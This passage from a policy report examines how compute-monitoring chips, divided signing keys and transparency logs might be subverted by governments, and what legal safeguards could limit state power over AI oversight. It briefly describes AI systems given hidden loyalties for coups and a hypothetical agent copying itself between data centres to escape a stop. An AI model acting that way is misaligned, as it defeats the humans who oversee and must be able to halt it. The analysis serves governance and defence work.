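A public log lists the fingerprints of all signed versions. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can remove them unnoticed. Suppose Tally's chips install software only if it comes with a receipt from the log. If the government orders a special version for one data centre, Tally must log it or the chips will not install it. Once it is logged, foreign regulators will see a version they never received. Major web browsers already require similar receipts for most website certificates.

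The government might order the log's operator to issue a receipt and hide the entry. Syta and colleagues proposed a safeguard in 2015 in which many independent witnesses sign each statement before devices accept it. This adds a second threshold, so if enough witnesses refuse to sign, they could block an urgent repair. A log also helps with a problem noted in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A key holder can easily prove that it signed an update, but proving that it never signed another would probably take evidence from every device that contains its key. If chips reject any unlogged update, a secret signature matters much less.

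The log would show that Tally's altered version exists, but not what it does. To learn that, outsiders need the source code, which is the human-readable text of the program, and a way to check that the machine code Tally signed was built from it. Small differences, such as the time of compilation, normally give each build a different fingerprint. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the same source gets the same result. If Tally publishes the honest source, whose build has the fingerprint 4, but signs a version with the fingerprint 5, a laboratory in another country can discover the mismatch within hours. If Tally had instead hidden the false count in the published source as a subtle mistake, the fingerprints would match, and finding the mistake would require an expert to read the code.

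The flexHEG designers also want open hardware, and point to existing projects such as OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip. If states distrust each other too much to share one design, two blocs could each supply a guard processor, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. This is in effect a two-of-two threshold built into the hardware, so neither bloc could forge a result through a hidden flaw in its own processor, but either could stop the device. The designers think it would be tolerable to double the security cost, for example from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

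For the factory, they propose resident observers from each major bloc, tests by someone other than the manufacturer, and random assignment of finished devices to customers, so that nobody could steer an altered batch to a chosen data centre. Inspectors would also examine about one device in 1,000 in detail. If a government had slipped in 1,000 altered devices, this sample would catch at least one about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63), provided the inspectors recognised the alteration. That might deter a state that needed thousands of altered chips for a secret training run. But stealing a powerful model may take only one altered device, which the sample would miss 99.9% of the time.

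An order to hand over keys fails if the provider cannot access them, as with the keys on Apple customers' own devices. But a government can still order the provider to withdraw the feature, or to sign an update that changes how the device uses its key. Tally could go further and make part of its software impossible to change, which would protect that part from later orders but also prevent any repairs to it.

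The easiest measure against secret orders is a warrant canary, a regular statement that a company has received none. If an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement so that readers can infer what happened. In 2016 the discussion site Reddit left its canary out of its annual transparency report, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment. Readers could not tell whether an order had arrived or, if so, what kind. Courts might treat the removal as a forbidden disclosure, and whether a government can force a company to keep publishing a false statement is largely untested. Dividing a key among states probably protects better against secrecy than a canary, because a government that wants a forged update must send the request to key holders abroad, whom it may have no legal power to silence.

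### Factories, machines and alliances

A chip checks all these signatures against a list of approved public keys, which the factory installs during assembly. The factory's host government could order a batch of chips that list seven of its own keys instead. Those chips would still require five signatures, but the government could supply all five. Inspectors could catch this by reading the list on sample chips. Each state that monitors production could also publish its own table of the finished devices' identity keys, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests, and outsiders could compare the tables. Both methods require continued access to the factory, which the host government can end.

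A state can also seize the machines on its territory. It could use them for anything the existing rules allowed until their firmware expired and the chips locked, but it would not gain the power to sign new rules. If it also managed to break into the enclosures of many chips at once, joint signing might increase its advantage, because its rivals' chips would still obey the rules and it could refuse to sign any change. The flexHEG paper warns that this risk might lead key states to reject binding rules altogether. It says an agreement limited to verification would probably be more stable, since the other side could respond as soon as it detected a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that physical inspection of data centres can often replace technical checks, although this too requires the state that holds the machines to let inspectors in.

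Seizing a holder's key is less useful to a government, since it gains only one share. But if the holder destroys the key to prevent seizure, the loss has the same effect as a permanent refusal. Six holders would remain, five would still have to sign, and two more refusals would block every update. The agreement therefore needs a way to replace a holder without using the lost key.

A threshold also does not protect against holders who willingly act together. In the seven-state example, China, India and Brazil all belong to the BRICS group and could agree to block any update, without a legal order to anyone. Their many disagreements are part of what makes the arrangement safe, but those disagreements may not last as long as the chips do. Once an alliance holds three shares, it can also block the update that would take one of them away.

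## What limits on state power over AI oversight have been proposed?

Dividing a key between states requires an agreement that no states have signed. Until they do, a government's own laws are the main limits on how it may use AI oversight. Most proposals for such laws concern the United States, because the leading developers are American.

### The case for compulsion

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for legislation on 30 November 2026 because a safety rule that developers may refuse binds only those who already agree with it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his warning that "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk even if the others were careful. In September, six AI companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026,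 *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Two months later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

There is also a democratic argument. Somebody has to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for faster progress, and voters can remove a government but not a company's board. If a legislature lowered the reporting threshold and Tally could refuse to install the new one, a private company could veto the law.

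*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) offers some evidence that the power to intervene is often missing. In about 80% of 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, economic and social harms mostly continued for lack of legal authority or institutions. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, mostly continued because nobody had the technical means to stop them. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figures are rough. They still suggest that a new legal power would do little about agents unless someone also built a way to stop them, which a government could then misuse as another access mechanism.

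### The fear of a seizure of power

Anyone planning a coup has always needed soldiers and officials to obey. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue that advanced AI could remove this need. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. Insiders could build hidden loyalties into systems that an army later adopts. A small group could also keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

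Oversight tools could help such a group. A government that licenses training runs could deny licenses to its rivals and secretly exempt its own laboratory. Inspectors' reports could reveal what critics or foreign states were building, and a remote shutdown mechanism could disable their systems during a disputed election or a war.

Nobody has yet staged the kind of coup the report describes. There is better evidence of a smaller abuse. In August 2026, a California court found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The coup report counts AI company executives among the possible plotters, and it recommends more government oversight of AI projects, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider sharing of the most capable systems. The danger it describes is power that a few people can use without anyone else's help or knowledge.

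### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause but wants the law to slow the most advanced developers. They would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the model for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. A much stronger model could not help develop its successors until after a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and another rule would limit the pace of the whole industry.

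Under one proposal, the government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Stanton quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process", to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The condition is a sensible response to the unpublished letter that Anthropic received in June, but Congress would still have to settle who signs an order, how long it lasts and who hears an appeal. An older proposal from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, would let independent auditors prohibit a release themselves. Ministers would then be further from the decision, although some auditors would work inside government and the rest would need government accreditation.

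David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company would shape the rules to suit itself. He argued that businesses making small custom models, unlike big laboratories, cannot absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits. Sacks had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

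Thresholds partly answer Sacks's objection. According to Quartz (2026), a framework that Anthropic published in June would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. Few startups come near those figures. But Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them compliance costs, and VandeHei and Allen point out that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and alter them. Raising the thresholds would answer more of Sacks's objection but leave more of those models unregulated.

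Sacks also criticised Anthropic in March for wanting a "permissioning regime in Washington" for chips and models, as MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported. Such a regime would let the government withhold permission from companies it dislikes. He would instead leave safety to developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, which does not address what to do if one company refuses.

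### What the executive order left open

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 a week before the June letter to Anthropic. Perez explains that it recognises the risks of frontier AI but does not specify who may halt a model. Under one clause, the order's provisions on new models cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or approval before release. Companies let the government's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models under voluntary agreements. In June OpenAI delayed a model at the government's request, under protest.

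Voluntary review offers a company little protection. OpenAI had no order to challenge, no judge had approved the request, and no law set a date for it to end. The government also lacked a licensing power, but it used export law to act against Anthropic. Just Security warned that without broader safety rules the Commerce Department might have no option but "one-off, private directives". According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), some AI executives who had supported deregulation soon called this improvised approach worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

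### Licensing and the American Constitution

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a more formal system in which a developer must show that a model is safe before an agency allows its training or release. Aviation, drug and nuclear regulators already work this way. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because American courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides questions of great economic or political importance.

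They think such licensing would probably survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. They also think the amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, though the law is unsettled. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A district court agreed that software could be protected speech, but the case ended without a binding precedent. Making AI research secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does for some nuclear research, would be harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

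Even where the US Constitution allows the government to license speech, it restricts the procedure. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the licensing board to decide within a short, fixed period and a court to rule promptly afterwards. If judges treated AI licences the same way, developers would get a time limit and a usable appeal. However, Mark and Scher warn that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI.

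A deadline can also weaken oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires CAISI to evaluate models before release but does not let it block them. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so an agency with too few staff would have little effect.

### Six safeguards

The table compares these proposals against six limits on government orders and shows how each would work in an emergency.

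| Safeguard | What it guards against | How the proposals compare | Effect in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statute | Officials stretching an old law | Amodei's plan and licensing need one; the executive order is not one | No delay if lawmakers pass it beforehand |
| Independent approval | Orders aimed at critics or rivals | Amodei wants independent tests but leaves the decision to government | Delays a stop if it must come first |
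| Ban on weakening security for everyone | Hidden access in shared software | Australia has a version; Amodei's five principles do not include one | No delay to an ordinary stop |
| Time limit | Temporary orders becoming permanent | Amodei's 60 to 90 days cover a model's use in research, not a block on its release | No delay, though officials must justify a renewal |
| Eventual publication | Secret exemptions and false reports | Amodei objects to secrecy but leaves the rules to Congress | No delay, because it comes later |
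| Usable appeal | Unlawful or mistaken orders | Licensing would allow one; a voluntary request gives nothing to appeal | Delays a stop only if the appeal suspends it |

The ban on weakening security fits awkwardly with Perez's proposed duty to maintain the capacity to stop AI agents at every place where someone could halt them, including the data centres they run on. That duty would be a permanent capability order. A lawmaker could reconcile the two by requiring a stop mechanism that reveals no data and cannot change what the system reports, but a thief who obtained the mechanism could still use it.

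Independent approval is the safeguard most likely to delay an order, but it can come after the order takes effect. British law lets a minister issue an urgent interception warrant that lapses unless a Judicial Commissioner approves it within three working days. Similar rules could work for AI without delaying an emergency shutdown. Suppose a regulator learns on a Monday that an agent is copying itself between data centres, and orders three operators to shut down their chips immediately. A judge has until Thursday to confirm the order. A confirmed order lasts 14 days, and the regulator needs new evidence to renew it. The operators can appeal immediately, but the chips stay off during the appeal. The regulator publishes the order after 90 days.

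An order for Tally to sign altered firmware should follow a different rule. Engineers would need time to write and test the software, so a judge could consider the order before they began. The damage would also be harder to undo, because an operator can restart a chip after a successful appeal, but a court cannot make a disclosed key secret again. Demands for keys or new access should therefore require a judge's approval in advance, while judges can review most emergency stops afterwards.

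Stopping an AI system can also do harm, for example if a hospital relies on it. Perez compares this to pressing an escalator's red stop button without cause, which can injure the riders. He found binding requirements to stop AI in only seven of forty laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe and Asia. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to restart.

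An appeal is of little use if the government can end the case by withdrawing the order. The disputes over the San Bernardino iPhone, Britain's first notice to Apple and the June letter to Anthropic all ended with the main legal question unanswered. A statute could let courts rule on an order after it has ended, so that the next company to receive a similar order would know whether it was lawful.

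Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department publicly explain the threat from Anthropic's models, what the company had to fix, and whether other models might face similar restrictions. The department could have done this without describing how to bypass the safeguards, and the explanation would have helped outsiders judge whether officials had singled Anthropic out.

### What foreign states would still need

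These safeguards mainly protect people who can vote, read the published order and go to court. A foreign regulator that relies on Tally's count may only be able to read the order, possibly years too late. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no free-speech rights under the American Constitution.

Independent approval would not reassure a foreign government much either. A judge in Tally's country would ask whether the order was lawful and necessary for that country's security. An order to send a rival state a false report might pass that test, so even an honest judge could approve it.

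The same law can also look different from abroad. Stanton reports that Amodei wants to combine domestic safety rules with strong controls on chip exports to China and a block on China's remote use of foreign data centres. American voters might see this as serving both safety and security, while Chinese officials could reasonably see it as designed partly to keep their country behind, even if the appeals process were fair to American companies.

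Diplomacy has only begun to address this. In his essay, Amodei welcomes American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has endorsed the idea. The principle does not specify which humans should have control or which government may give them orders.

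A treaty on AI oversight would need to forbid each member from ordering anyone to falsify a shared report or secretly alter the equipment that produces it. Members would have to write this ban into their own law, so that an engineer at Tally could refuse such an order and have a defence in court. They would also have to tell each other promptly about any order affecting shared equipment, even if the public learned of it later. Governments would resist sharing this information, but Britain let Apple brief senior American officials about the notice that Britain was refusing to confirm in public.

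Other members would need somewhere to complain, such as a joint panel that could see secret evidence and question key holders. Emergencies would need a separate rule, which might let a state shut down chips on its own territory for a few days but require other members' consent to continue or to shut down chips elsewhere. Without such a rule, a member could call a trade dispute an emergency and shut down its rivals' systems.

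A government willing to break its own law could also break a treaty, so the members would still need divided keys and inspections. The treaty would add an agreed response if inspectors found that a member had ordered a false count. The others could suspend its access to shared equipment or stop observing their own limits. That threat would deter a government only if it expected to be caught.
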